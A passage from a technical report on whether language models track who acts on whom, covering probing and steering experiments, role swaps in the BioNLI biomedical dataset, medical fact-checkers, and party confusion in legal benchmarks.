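The model favours the right answer every time. Averaged over position, the log-odds of answering "doctor" are (8.75 + 8.37)/2 = 8.56 when the doctor is the agent and (−1.00 − 2.38)/2 = −1.69 when the doctor is the patient. The difference is 8.56 − (−1.69) = 10.25, so the odds of answering "doctor" are about 28,000 times higher when the doctor is the agent. Position has a much smaller effect. Naming the doctor first raises the log-odds by 0.38 when the doctor is the agent and by 1.38 when the doctor is the patient.

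The model also favors "doctor" regardless of the roles in the sentence. The midpoint of 8.56 and −1.69 is about 3.4, so without the effect of roles, "doctor" would be about 30 times as likely as "lawyer", perhaps because doctors usually do the treating. This bias explains why the model is nearly certain in the first two rows but gives the wrong answer a 27% chance in the third.

### The binding score

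The gap of 10.25 shows that the model uses roles to answer, but not where it stores them. To test the workspace, Dawlah and colleagues estimated a direction for each participant that should push the model's answer towards "this one is the agent". They added that direction to the model's internal state at one layer, then ran the test again with the opposite push. For each push, they calculated a difference of differences:

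change in gap = (agent − patient log-odds with the push) − (agent − patient log-odds without it)

For the doctor and the lawyer, the second bracket is 10.25. The binding score is the average change over the two pushes, with its sign reversed.

If a push raises all four log-odds by 1, the gap stays at 10.25 and the change is zero. The push has made "doctor" a more likely answer without affecting who holds which role. A push that altered the role should have more effect on sentences where the doctor holds the opposite role, which would shrink the gap. A fall from 10.25 to 8.25 under both pushes would give a binding score of 2. The score also has to exceed those from control pushes of the same strength, such as one along the direction for a chef who is not in the sentence.

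The next table gives the results at the main layer the researchers tested in each model. The probes were meant to recover a participant's role at the end of the sentence.

| | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer tested | 48 of 64 | 36 of 48 | 46 of 62 |
| Role questions answered correctly | 79.0% | 88.3% | 99.0% |
| Probe accuracy, full internal state | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
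| Probe accuracy, workspace only | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |
| Probe accuracy, random part of the same size | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| Binding score exceeds controls | No | No | No |
| Removing the workspace specifically harms role answers | No | No | Yes |

No model passed the binding test. On Gemma-3-12B, pushes in the two directions changed the answers, moving the log-odds by +0.94 and −0.99, but the binding score was −0.014, compared with −0.031 for the absent participant. On Gemma-3-27B-IT, the strongest push scored −0.18, compared with −0.22 for the control.

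These negative results are less secure than they look. To check the editing method, the researchers tried to turn one participant into another, such as the doctor into a nurse, and this barely changed any model's answers. The edits may therefore have been too weak to affect role information.

The last row comes from a different experiment, which removed the ten most active workspace directions at the word naming the participant. The researchers compared the effect on role questions with the effect on questions about which participant fits a professional cue. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, accuracy on role questions fell from 99.0% to 74.0%, while accuracy on the other questions stayed at 92.0%. Removing random directions barely reduced accuracy. Removing the most active directions at the end of the sentence instead had no effect, perhaps because the model had already used the roles by then. Gemma-3-12B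 lost accuracy on both kinds of question, so the damage was not specific to roles.

Gemma-3-27B-IT is the only one of the three models with further training to follow instructions, and it is also larger than Gemma-3-12B, so the experiment cannot show whether size or training explains the difference.

### What a probe can prove about use

A successful probe shows that someone with the right labels can recover a piece of information from a model's internal state. It does not show that the model's later layers use that information, or that the probe found the role itself rather than something correlated with it. The near-perfect probes in the table illustrate the second problem. When Dawlah and colleagues trained a probe on sentences about a doctor and a nurse or a teacher and a student, then tested it on a driver and a passenger, it scored 28%, which is worse than guessing. They attribute the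 low score to the probing set-up. The score was about 60% when the probe was applied at the participant's own word, so most of what the successful probes learned may be tied to particular nouns.

A failed probe proves even less, because the information may be at another word or in a form that a linear classifier cannot read.

To show that a model uses role information, a researcher has to change the model's internal state and see whether its answer changes in the expected way. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) identified neurons that respond selectively to agents, then switched them off. These neurons contributed to performance in small models but interfered with it in large ones. A neuron's response to agents therefore does not show that the model benefits from it.

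Some of this evidence is consistent with the claim that models contain role information but don't use it. RoBERTa's middle layers separated fitting from unfitting verbs better than its last layer did, and one of BERT's heads tracked the giver although BERT's sentence vectors mostly reflected construction. In a related test with pictures, *ROLECUE* (Abtahi and Maksud, 2026) found that Qwen3-VL-8B identified the agent in 99% of images and in every Japanese sentence that named the agent first, but judged only 63% of the image-sentence pairs correctly.

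*The Heuristic Core* found that BERT classifiers became much worse at role swaps when they lost a single attention head, so they did use some role information. The newer models in Dawlah and colleagues' study use it to answer most role questions correctly. Role information therefore seems to influence some of a model's outputs weakly and others strongly, rather than going unused. Fine-tuning on a few hundred swaps was enough to strengthen that influence for BERT on HANS, whereas the smallest GPT-2 may lack much of the information.

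### The reversal curse is a separate problem

The "reversal curse", which Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) discuss in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, is a failure of recall in which a model trained on "A is the father of B" cannot name B's father when the prompt does not contain that fact. Misreading a role swap is an error about a sentence the model is given. A model can fail at this kind of recall and still handle reversed roles in its input. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small models that completed "A is the father of B. B is the son of" correctly more than 95% of the time, although such models were much worse at recalling trained facts in reverse.

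## Reversed mechanisms in biomedical text

In biomedical papers, the entities that can be swapped are drugs, genes, proteins and diseases, and the finding is often which one acts on the other. A drug that boosts protein A should reduce protein B's activity if A inhibits B, but may do nothing to B if B inhibits A. The two claims about inhibition use the same words and either could plausibly be a paper's conclusion, so a program that checks claims against the literature has to get the direction right.

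In *Enhancing Biomedical Relation Extraction with Directionality*, Lai, Wei and colleagues (2025) marked the subject and object of 10,864 relations in a dataset of 1,000 biomedical abstracts from PubMed. The original annotators had recorded, for example, that the gene SAA and a group of enzymes called MAP kinases are positively related, but not that SAA activates the enzymes.

They then trained a relative of BERT to find related pairs and give the type and direction of each relation. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of reported relations that are correct with the share of real relations that the classifier finds. F1 was 56.1% for pairs and relation types, and 48.6% when the direction also had to be right. The ratio of these scores implies the classifier gave the wrong direction for about 13% of the relations it otherwise got right. For fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 and Llama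 3.2, the figure was 14% to 15%. Some of these errors are not reversals, because a classifier could also call a directed relation undirected. Direction was hardest for pairs of genes, partly because many of those relations have types like "bind", which have no obvious subject.

### Two meanings of "direction"

A program can make the claim "A inhibits B" false in several ways, and only one of them tests roles.

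| Edit | Result | What reveals the change |
|---|---|---|
| Role swap | B inhibits A | Only the order of the names |
| Entity replacement | A inhibits C | A new name, unless C is also in the abstract |
| Polarity reversal | A activates B | A different verb |
| Negation | A does not inhibit B | An added "not" |

Biomedical papers often use "direction" to mean polarity, or whether something goes up or down. In *REPAIR* (2026), a method for training search tools on scientific text, "fact-direction reversal" means changing an increase into a decrease, and one of the "entity swaps" replaces sucrose with fructose. *How Well Do LLMs Understand Drug Mechanisms?* (2025) tests models on drug mechanisms altered so that one interaction has the opposite effect. These errors can be as harmful as a role swap, but a model can detect them without tracking who acts on whom.

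### How BioNLI makes false conclusions

*BioNLI* (Bastan, Surdeanu and Balasubramanian, 2022) is the main biomedical dataset with real role swaps. The dataset was built from PubMed abstracts that end with a sentence like "We conclude that …". The concluding sentence is the true hypothesis, and the 3 to 15 sentences before it are the premise. Bastan and colleagues kept conclusions in which one protein or chemical regulates another, and tagged the two names as regulator and regulated entity. The dataset has 13,489 true conclusions and about 27,000 false ones. It has only two labels, so it merges neutral and contradiction, as HANS does.

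Two of the nine ways of making a false conclusion are role swaps. One swaps the names but leaves the tags in place, and the other swaps the positions of the names along with their tags. The paper's example is about abscisic acid (ABA), a plant hormone that raises the pH inside barley cells, written pH(i).

| Version | Text without the tags | Tag on the first name | Tag on the second name |
|---|---|---|---|
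| True conclusion | ABA-induced pH(i) increase | Regulated | Regulator |
| Names swapped | pH-induced ABA(i) increase | Regulated | Regulator |
| Positions swapped | pH-induced ABA(i) increase | Regulator | Regulated |

Without the tags, the two swapped versions are the same sentence. The tags in the true conclusion also look wrong, because ABA raises the pH and so should be the regulator. They look wrong in the paper's other printed example too, which tags uracil as the regulator although the true conclusion is that a proton gradient probably does not drive uracil out of yeast cells. Two examples don't show how common the problem is, but it affects some of the results below.

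Five more edits follow simple rules. They replace one of the names with another from the abstract, replace it with one from outside, negate a verb, change a number, or exchange a term such as "inhibition" for its opposite. The last two methods use a language model. In one, the model writes its own conclusions from the abstract, and the program keeps those that differ enough from the real one and get the relation wrong. In the other, a model must include or avoid certain words. For example, it may have to use both names with their tags exchanged, which makes it write a new sentence with the roles reversed.

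### Scores for each kind of false conclusion

Bastan and colleagues fine-tuned PubMedBERT and BioLinkBERT, two BERT-style models pretrained on biomedical text. They also trained versions that were given only the conclusion, without the abstract. The table gives the share of false conclusions that BioLinkBERT rejected.

| How the program made the conclusion false | Number in the test set | Conclusion only | Abstract and conclusion |
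|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped names | 2,000 | 91% | 97% |
| Swapped positions | 2,000 | 93% | 98% |
| Replaced a name with one from outside the abstract | 1,524 | 64% | 99% |
| Replaced a name with one from the abstract | 15 | 33% | 50% |
| Negated a verb | 810 | 82% | 86% |
| Changed a number | 314 | 54% | 81% |
| Exchanged a term for its opposite | 340 | 48% | 59% |
| Constrained generator | 102 | 53% | 56% |
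| Unconstrained generator | 21 | 33% | 57% |

The paper's summary reports 97% on simple role changes and 55% on the constrained generator's conclusions, but the 55% is BioLinkBERT's average over four rows of the table, including two rule-based edits. On the constrained generator's conclusions alone, BioLinkBERT scored 56% and PubMedBERT 60%.

The paper's overall score, in the mid-70s, also makes the task look harder than it was for these classifiers. The 76% figure for all false conclusions matches the unweighted average of the nine rows, which counts a row of 15 examples as much as a row of 2,000. If every example counts equally, BioLinkBERT rejected about 93% of the false conclusions.

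These shares have to be compared with the share of true conclusions that the classifier accepted. The paper doesn't report this share, but it can be calculated from the F1 of 0.77 for true conclusions. The test set has 2,000 true conclusions, and the table implies that BioLinkBERT accepted about 490 false ones. If it accepted t true ones, then F1 = 2t/(t + 490 + 2,000). Setting this to 0.77 gives t ≈ 1,560, or 78% of the true conclusions.

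### What the 97% can mean

A classifier that was not given the abstract, and so could not check the roles against the evidence, rejected 91% of the conclusions with swapped names and 93% of those with swapped positions. The same calculation from its F1 of 0.68 suggests that it accepted about 88% of the true conclusions, so it was not rejecting everything.

These estimates give a range for pair accuracy, the share of matched items with both answers right. For a true conclusion and its name-swapped version, BioLinkBERT's pair accuracy was between 79% and 88% without the abstract and between 75% and 78% with it. PubMedBERT's was between 70% and 80% without the abstract and between 73% and 77% with it. The abstract therefore did not clearly help either classifier tell a conclusion from its swapped version.

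Bastan and colleagues attribute the classifiers' success to the tags. A classifier can learn that the name tagged as regulator should be the subject and the name tagged as regulated should be the object, then reject sentences that break this pattern. This explains success on the swapped positions, where the tags move, but not on the swapped names, where the tags stay where they were in the true conclusion.

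The program's edits leave other clues. In the example, the "(i)" that means "inside the cell" ends up attached to ABA. A classifier may also learn which substances usually regulate others, and so reject the claim that a pH change induces a hormone, regardless of the abstract. Kim and colleagues' hypothesis-only classifier rejected reversed captions in much the same way.

Swaps also made up 48% of the false conclusions in the training data, so the 97% resembles the HANS scores after retraining on HANS-like examples. In addition, scientists wrote all the true conclusions, whereas a program altered every swapped one. A fairer test would remove the tags, use pairs of proteins in which either could plausibly act on the other, and include true conclusions that a program had reworded, for example into the passive.

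The biomedical experts who reviewed the dataset looked at 50 false conclusions, all from the two generators, so nobody checked the labels of the swaps. Most swaps are probably false, but Bastan and colleagues note that the relations in their dataset can hold in both directions. In a feedback loop, for instance, each of two proteins regulates the other, so a swapped conclusion could be true.

### Why the generated conclusions were harder

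The generators produce whole new sentences, so their false conclusions lack the traces of a mechanical edit. Some of these conclusions are also role reversals, but the paper gives no separate score for them. In the yeast example, the generated conclusion was that a proton gradient and ATP, the cell's energy supply, help uracil to leave the cell. The real conclusion was that the proton gradient probably does not drive uracil's exit.

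However, some of the generated conclusions are not false. Experts checked 25 from each generator and found that 21 from the constrained one and 22 from the unconstrained one were false. The barley example seems to include a mislabelled conclusion, that the ABA-induced rise in pH precedes expression of the gene RAB-16. The dataset counts it as false, but almost the same statement appears in the abstract. The generator had probably been told to swap the tags, and because the original tags were the wrong way round, the resulting sentence was correct. A classifier that accepted it would be marked wrong.

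If about 16% of the constrained generator's conclusions are true, a perfect classifier would score about 84% on them. Mislabelled examples therefore explain less than half of the gap between 97% and 56%. A shortage of training examples explains some of the rest. Only 547 of the 8,508 false conclusions in the training data came from the constrained generator. When Bastan and colleagues used a smaller, more balanced training set, in which the generator supplied 586 of the 2,754 false conclusions, BioLinkBERT's score on these conclusions rose from 56% to 68%, while its scores on the two kinds of swap fell from 97% and 98% to 96%.

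Bastan and colleagues also grouped each true conclusion with all its false versions and counted the correct answers in each group. They report that no group was completely right and that only 30% of groups were at least 70% right. These figures cannot come from the classifier in the table. The development set has 3,000 groups, nearly all with at least four members, so a group usually needs at least two errors to fall below 70%. For 70% of the groups to do so, the classifier would have to make more than 4,000 errors. At the rates in the table, it would make about 800 on the false conclusions, so even if it also rejected all 3,000 true ones, the total would be below 4,000.

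The paper's analysis of 50 errors is more informative about roles. The classifier confused two mechanisms in the same abstract in 18% of them and misread a noun phrase in 20%. Bastan and colleagues point out that a hyphen can determine which name is the subject and which is the object. "ABA-induced pH increase" puts the cause first, like an active sentence, but the verb is a passive participle.

*Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 56 language models in 12 languages on six medical datasets, including BioNLI. The best two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, each scored about 77% overall. That figure combines results from BioNLI, another NLI dataset and four sets of multiple-choice questions, so it is a poor measure of how well the models handle reversed mechanisms.

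### NLI models as checkers of medical text

BioNLI tests classifiers on the task directly, but many researchers use NLI models to check other text. *Explainable Biomedical Claim Verification with Large Language Models* (2025) defines checking a claim against its evidence as an NLI task with two labels, "support" and "contradict". Such a checker can make the same mistakes as any other NLI classifier. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) lists lexical overlap among the main causes of error in a small verifier built on a one-billion-parameter model, which accepted some claims because they shared words with the source.

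*PlainQAFact* tests such checkers on plain-language medical summaries. It takes 200 summaries written by scientists and makes a false version of each by replacing medical terms with related ones. It then scores each checker by AUC, the probability that the checker rates a randomly chosen true summary above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

| Checker | How it works | AUC |
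|---|---|---|
| DAE | Tests whether the source entails each grammatical link between words | 56.8% |
| SummaC | Applies an NLI model to pairs of sentences | 61.7% |
| AlignScore | Uses a RoBERTa model trained on several matching tasks | 75.9% |
| PlainQAFact | Asks questions about the summary and compares the answers with the source | 90.2% |
| GPT-4o | Judges the summary directly | 98.4% |

The two entailment-based checkers did little better than guessing, although the replacement terms had been chosen partly because an NLI model classified them as contradictions. One likely reason is that plain-language summaries add background. Experts classed 44% of the sentences in a similar set of summaries as explanations, and about two thirds of those could not be confirmed from the abstracts. A checker that uses only the abstract will therefore give low scores to many true sentences.

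The ranking also depends on the data. On FareBio, a set of summaries that language models wrote, SummaC scored 82.5%, GPT-4o 75.7% and PlainQAFact 66.1%. That set has only 33 false summaries and many doubtful labels, so the different ranking may not mean much. None of these experiments tests role reversal, though a question-based checker could in principle catch a reversed mechanism, since "What inhibits B?" has a different answer after the swap.

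Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, compared an NLI model's scores with human ratings of clinical trial summaries. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 1,800 summaries of 200 trials for doctors, patients and insurers. The NLI model took the trial record as the premise and each summary sentence as a hypothesis, and the score was the average probability of entailment. One person rated 51 summaries on six criteria, such as factual accuracy and risk reporting. The correlation between the NLI score and the overall rating was 0.30, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.53. For unsupported claims, the most common problem, the correlation was −0.06.

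Williams suggests that a plausible invented claim gets a normal entailment score because nothing in the record contradicts it. But an NLI model should call such a claim neutral, which would lower its entailment score. Another explanation is that the model gave low scores to nearly everything. The average entailment probability was between 16% and 25% for all three language models, so many well-supported sentences must have scored low too, which makes the unsupported ones hard to pick out. The ratings have no criterion for role errors, although a trial summary can easily contain one, such as stating that the placebo worked better than the drug.

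*Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) tested six factuality checkers on summaries of news, conversations and some clinical text. One of them, SummaC, was much less accurate on summaries where surface features such as word overlap were misleading. Its scores changed when a summary was reworded without changing its meaning, and rose when the researchers added sentences with no content.

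Prompting GPT-4o-mini to judge the summaries was more reliable, but its judgements partly depended on its prior knowledge. The model preferred a true but unsupported summary to a supported one in 3.1% of cases when the source contradicted well-known facts, compared with 0.2% when the source was accurate. Similarly, a model that has learned that A inhibits B may accept that claim even when the source paper reports the opposite.

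### Using an NLI model to build the test

If an NLI model helps choose a benchmark's examples, the benchmark can inherit its blind spots. In *CLIMATEVIZ*, Su, Si and colleagues (2025) built a set of claims about climate charts and had GPT-4o write 23,190 false versions by changing trends, exaggerating, or swapping one measure for another. They kept the 20,148 that an MNLI-trained classifier labelled as contradicting the original claim, and experts reviewed those.

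The experts could catch claims that the classifier wrongly kept, but not false claims that it wrongly discarded. Su and colleagues made no role swaps, so the filter probably discarded few false claims. If they had, a classifier that followed the lexical overlap heuristic would have discarded the swaps as entailed, and the benchmark would have lost the examples that are hardest for such classifiers. The replacement terms in *PlainQAFact* carry a similar risk, because an NLI model helped choose them.

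### Claims with several conditions

Scientific claims often combine several statements, and a checker might verify only the main one. Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Verification Fails* that existing benchmarks cannot detect this, because the benchmarks' false claims usually have one conspicuous error, such as a changed number or a reversed trend. A model that checks only the most prominent condition will reject those claims for the right reason.

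To separate the two strategies, Liu and colleagues built claims with a true main statement but a false, less prominent condition. For example, a claim might correctly report that a drug reduced pain but wrongly add that it did so in every age group. They started from a true claim and its source, had GPT-5-mini graph the facts and the conclusions that follow from them, corrupted one of the conclusions, and rewrote the claim to match. People then removed ambiguous examples, leaving about 200 false claims for each of three benchmarks. The table shows results for NLI4CT, which uses clinical trial reports.

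| Model | True claims accepted | Ordinary false claims rejected | Claims with a less prominent error rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2% | 94.1% | 88.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7% | 91.6% | 86.2% |
| o4-mini | 86.1% | 91.1% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.1% | 86.6% | 73.9% |

All eight commercial models in the study did worse on the new claims. With about 200 claims in each group, the drops of about five points for GPT-5.4 and Claude are roughly two standard errors, so chance could explain much of either drop alone. The drops of 13 and 14 points for Gemini and o4-mini are too large for that. Claude's good score in the last column is partly due to its tendency to reject claims, since it also rejected about a quarter of the true ones.

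Liu and colleagues then looked for the cause. Giving the models a list of the relevant facts from the source did not help consistently, so the models had probably found those facts already. Adding statements about how the facts combine did help. Instructing Gemini to accept a claim only if the source supported every part of it made it reject more of the new claims, but also more true ones, so it became stricter without getting better at telling the two apart.

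This study does not test role swaps, and its results don't carry over to them directly. When the whole claim is "A inhibits B", a single sentence in the source can refute the reversed version. By Liu and colleagues' definition, the reversed version is an ordinary false claim, the kind that the models usually rejected. The finding is more relevant to longer claims, such as "The drug shrank the tumours because protein A inhibits protein B". A model that checks only whether the tumours shrank would miss a reversal of the proteins' roles in the second half.

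## Reversed parties in legal text

A software contract might say that "the Licensee shall indemnify the Licensor", meaning that the Licensee covers the Licensor's losses if, for example, a customer sues the Licensor over the software. Swapping the roles gives "the Licensor shall indemnify the Licensee", which has the same six words but makes the Licensor pay. Both clauses are ordinary, and a contract can contain both, so whether the swapped version is true depends on the rest of the contract.

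No published benchmark appears to reverse the parties in legal clauses and score models on the result, so how often models accept such a reversal is unknown. Error rates from photo captions or from BioNLI's abstracts can't serve as estimates, because legal text has its own difficulties and its own clues. Existing legal tests do show how much an answer can depend on the party, and how well models follow other changes to a legal question.

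### What makes the parties hard to follow

Legal writing often gives the parties paired names, such as licensor and licensee or employer and employee. The two names differ only in their endings, and both usually refer to people or companies, so a clause with the parties reversed rarely sounds absurd. A classifier can't reject "The licensor must indemnify the licensee" without reading the premise, as it could "A woman is used by an umbrella."

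Tenants usually pay landlords, so a model can get most payment clauses right without tracking roles. It would then be most likely to fail on unusual clauses, such as one in which the landlord pays the tenant to leave early, and readers most need to notice those.

Defined terms separate a party's name from its duties. A contract typically introduces "Acme Ltd (the 'Licensee')" near the start and writes only "Licensee" afterwards. To check the claim that Acme must cover Beta's losses, a model has to combine the indemnity clause with two definitions that may be many pages earlier. If it swaps the definitions, it assigns each company the other's duties, even if it reads every clause correctly.

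Passive clauses can leave out the party with the duty. "The Licensor shall be indemnified against all claims" omits the party who must pay, and "Rent shall be paid monthly" omits both the payer and the recipient.

Statutes and standard terms also contain rules about whole classes of people, such as "A tenant shall notify the landlord of any damage". This rule requires each tenant to notify their own landlord. Applying it means working out who the tenant is in a particular case, and someone who sublets a flat is one person's tenant and another's landlord.

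### Questions about contracts

*ContractNLI* (Koreeda and Manning, 2021) treats contract review as an NLI task. The premise is a whole contract, and the hypothesis is a statement such as "Some obligations of Agreement may survive termination". A model assigns one of the three usual NLI labels and marks the passages that support its answer. The dataset has 607 non-disclosure agreements, in which a party promises to keep information secret.

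Koreeda and Manning identified negation by exception as one source of difficulty. For example, a clause that forbids a company to share information "except with its employees" supports the claim that employees may see it, although the main verb is negative. A model that gets a contract question wrong may have misread an exception, overlooked the relevant passage or attributed the promise to the wrong party, and an overall score can't separate these errors. The example about termination names no party, so a model could answer it without knowing who promised what.

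*LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) came closer to separating the parties. It assembled 162 legal tasks from 36 sources, with many of the tasks written by legal professionals, and tested 20 language models. Two paired tasks concern affiliates, which are companies under common ownership. In one, the model must decide whether a licence comes from the licensor's affiliates or covers their intellectual property. In the other, it must decide whether the licence extends to the licensee's affiliates. *ContractEval* (2025) uses the same two questions to test language models that review commercial contracts.

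Two invented clauses illustrate what the pair can test:

| Clause | Do the licensor's affiliates grant the licence? | Do the licensee's affiliates receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| The Licensor grants the Licensee and its Affiliates a licence. | No | Yes |
| The Licensor and its Affiliates grant the Licensee a licence. | Yes | No |

A model that looked only for the word "Affiliates" near a licence would answer "yes" four times and be right twice. But LegalBench scores the two tasks separately, and if most of the clauses with the answer "no" don't mention affiliates, the same model could do well on both. Testing whether a model tracks the roles would mean asking both questions about matched clauses like these and reporting pair accuracy.

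### Who holds a duty in a lease

The sentence "Tenant shall pay the rent to the Landlord" creates an obligation for the tenant and an entitlement for the landlord. *Agent-Specific Deontic Modality Detection in Legal Language* (Sancheti, Garimella and colleagues, 2022) presents a dataset built around this difference, with about 7,000 labelled sentences from 23 leases. Crowd workers saw a sentence and the name of one party, then chose every label that applied to that party: obligation, entitlement, prohibition, permission, no obligation, no entitlement, or none of these. If a sentence mentioned both parties, workers labelled it once for each. They also marked the words that created each duty or right, such as "shall" or "is responsible for".

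Sancheti and colleagues then fine-tuned RoBERTa-large to predict the labels. When the input included the party, the model got all the labels right for 76.7% of the test items, with an average F1 of 77.9. Without the party, those figures fell to 49.5% and 57.5. The gap is large because a model that isn't given the party has to give the same answer for the tenant and the landlord, and for the rent sentence that answer can be right for at most one of them.

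This result shows that the labels depend on the party, but it doesn't show that the model worked out who owed what to whom. In the training leases, tenants had more obligations and prohibitions than landlords, and fewer entitlements and permissions. "Shall" made up 45% of the marked words. A model could therefore learn that "Tenant" plus "shall" usually means an obligation, without checking whether the tenant is the subject of "shall".

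In another experiment in the same paper, one version of the model received only the party and the words that the annotators had marked, without the rest of the sentence. It got all the labels right for more than 80% of the items, more than the model that read whole sentences without the marks. The marks also made the task easier because items labelled "none", about 30% of the test, have no marked words. Even so, the result suggests that such a shortcut can work well, since the model had almost no information about who was the subject and who the object.

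The model also did worse on other kinds of contract when Sancheti and colleagues tested it on 154 sentences from rental templates and 470 from employment contracts. They trained two more versions with placeholders in place of the parties' names.

| Party names in the training data | F1, rental templates | F1, employment contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Original names, such as "Tenant" | 68.9 | 48.3 |
| The same placeholder for a party every time | 50.7 | 50.3 |
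| Placeholders assigned at random in each sentence | 65.9 | 65.4 |

With random placeholders, a party's name can't reveal its usual duties, so the model has to rely more on the rest of the sentence. The model with placeholders scored 17 points higher than the original on employment contracts and only three points lower on rental templates. This fits the idea that the original model had partly learned what tenants and landlords usually do. But the test contains no reversed sentences, so a model could still rely on other clues, such as whether the sentence is about rent or repairs.

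Sancheti and colleagues included only sentences that mention a party, because they assumed that other sentences create no duty for a particular party. On average, 76% of the sentences in a contract mentioned one. Passive sentences that mention neither party are therefore missing from the data.

### Party confusion in legal research tools

*Hallucination-Free?* (2024), an assessment of commercial AI tools for legal research, counted an answer as a hallucination if it was incorrect or if it wrongly claimed that a source supported it. An answer that reverses two parties counts as incorrect like any other false answer, so the overall hallucination rate can't show how common reversals are.

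Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *LexAgentHallu*, tested language models that use tools to search statutes and cases before answering questions about Chinese law. Their list of 27 error types includes "party confusion", such as reversing Party A and Party B or treating an agent as the principal, the person on whose behalf the agent acts.

The main results count all the error types together. The best of the 18 systems, Gemini 3.1 Pro with a simple search procedure, made at least one error in 89.0% of its attempts. This rate does not apply to ordinary legal questions, because for multiple-choice and similar questions, Zhou and colleagues kept only those that six other models had got wrong in all four of their attempts.

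When the systems answered such questions correctly, their reasoning still contained at least one legal error 68% of the time. A model may confuse the parties and still answer correctly if the answer doesn't depend on which party is which, and a test that checks only the answer would miss the mistake.

Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, tested whether models notice false claims about court decisions. Each premise is a full opinion from New York's highest court, and each hypothesis is a short claim of the kind lawyers put in brackets after a citation. A language model wrote true claims and then altered them. About half of the 3,396 claims contradict the opinion, a quarter follow from it, and a quarter have no support in it.

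Two of the alterations resemble a role swap:

- **"Distractor entity swap"** replaces one name with another from the same opinion. In this report's terms it is an entity replacement, though a hard one, because the new name does occur in the premise.
- **"Authority swap"** credits the majority's ruling to a dissenting judge, or the reverse. The claim then describes the right legal position but gives it to the wrong people.

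Neither alteration swaps the two parties to an action, as in a claim that the tenant sued the landlord when in fact the landlord sued the tenant. The best models reached 97% accuracy overall. They detected contradictions more reliably than unsupported claims, and invented but plausible citations lowered their scores the most. Current models can therefore check most claims against a long legal text, but a high score on these alterations doesn't establish that they would detect a reversal.

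### Do answers follow a legally relevant change?

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, edited the facts of Chinese criminal cases and tested whether models changed which statutes they applied. An edit might add a confession, change the amount stolen or make the defendant an intermediary in a bribe. On edits that should change the answer, GPT-5.2 scored 0.74 out of 1. LexGuard, which combines GPT-5.2 with a program that checks logical conditions, scored 0.84.

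Some edits change a person's role in the crime without swapping two people. The breakdown of LexGuard's results groups these edits with changes to the defendant's state of mind. This group has only 24 cases, and the correct answer changed in about seven of them. LexGuard scored 51% on identifying the specific crime in this group, the lowest of seven groups. That may point to a weakness in handling roles, but there are too few cases to be confident.

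A model can predict the right statutes in a case with several defendants without tracking who did what. In one example from the paper, suspect A caused a traffic accident, and B and C are guilty of harbouring an offender, but the correct list of statutes is identical for all three. A model that made B the driver and A the one who hid him would therefore get the same score for its statutes.

Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, kept the facts fixed and changed the legal question. For human rights cases, they might ask whether a state had violated the ban on torture instead of the right to private life. For Koreeda and Manning's contracts, they replaced one confidentiality obligation with an unrelated one. They tested seven open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters.

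The models' verdicts on the contracts changed in 43.3% to 50.0% of cases. An unchanged verdict isn't necessarily a mistake, because a contract may contain both obligations or neither. With 30 cases per model, a figure near 50% has a standard error of about nine percentage points. Merely rewording one set of human rights questions changed the verdict in 14% to 23% of cases, so some of the changes after a real substitution are probably noise.

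The lowest figures, 0% to 21.7%, come from a different edit, in which Sadhu and colleagues replaced only the name of the cited case with "Doe v. Roe". The models had to choose the correct summary of a US court's ruling. A model that bases its choice on the surrounding text has little reason to change its answer after this edit, so the low figures are weak evidence that models ignore the law.

The same method would work for reversed parties. A researcher could keep the contract fixed and ask whether the Licensee must indemnify the Licensor, then whether the Licensor must indemnify the Licensee. The test would need contracts in which the two answers differ, and passive rewordings that keep the roles. Neither kind of change in these studies requires a model to identify which of two named parties bears a duty.

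### Translating a clause into logic

Another approach is to translate the text into a notation that states the roles explicitly, then use a theorem prover, a program that works out what follows from a set of formulas, to judge the entailment. In first-order logic, the licence clause becomes Indemnify(licensee, licensor), with the party that pays listed first. The passive "the Licensor shall be indemnified by the Licensee" has the same formula, and the role swap becomes Indemnify(licensor, licensee). The prover treats these two formulas as different, but an error in the translation could still swap the parties.

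Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the language model LexGuard uses to extract facts can mistake who acted, and that this error can carry through to the verdict. If the model records a drug buyer as the seller, the logical check will correctly apply the law on selling drugs, but to the buyer.

Suo and Emami (2026) developed a way to score such translations. Their method, SIV, compares a translation with a trusted formula for the same sentence in three steps:

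1. It derives simpler statements that follow from the trusted formula. A correct translation must imply all of them.
2. It edits the trusted formula to produce wrong versions, for example by reversing the participants or changing "every" to "some". It keeps a wrong version only if the prover can show that it contradicts the trusted formula or is strictly stronger. A correct translation must imply none of these.
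3. It combines the results into a score and uses the failed checks to name the kind of error.

Suo and Emami tested SIV on 494 formulas with reversed participants. The sentences came from FOLIO, a dataset of general English with expert-written formulas, so the test did not cover legal text. The score fell for 99.8% of the reversals, but how often SIV correctly classified the error as a reversal depended on the kind of statement.

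| Kind of statement | Reversed formulas | Named as a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about named individuals | 127 | 88.2% |
| "For all" with several conditions | 176 | 12.5% |
| Simple "for all" | 49 | 8.2% |
| "For all" containing another "for all" or "some" | 86 | 8.1% |

### A rule about every tenant and landlord

The difference comes from how the prover recognises a reversal. SIV needs to know which relations are asymmetric. It gets this from a table of 427 predicates (logical terms such as "parent"). For an asymmetric relation like "parent", the table supplies the asymmetry axiom:

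∀x∀y (Parent(x, y) → ¬Parent(y, x))

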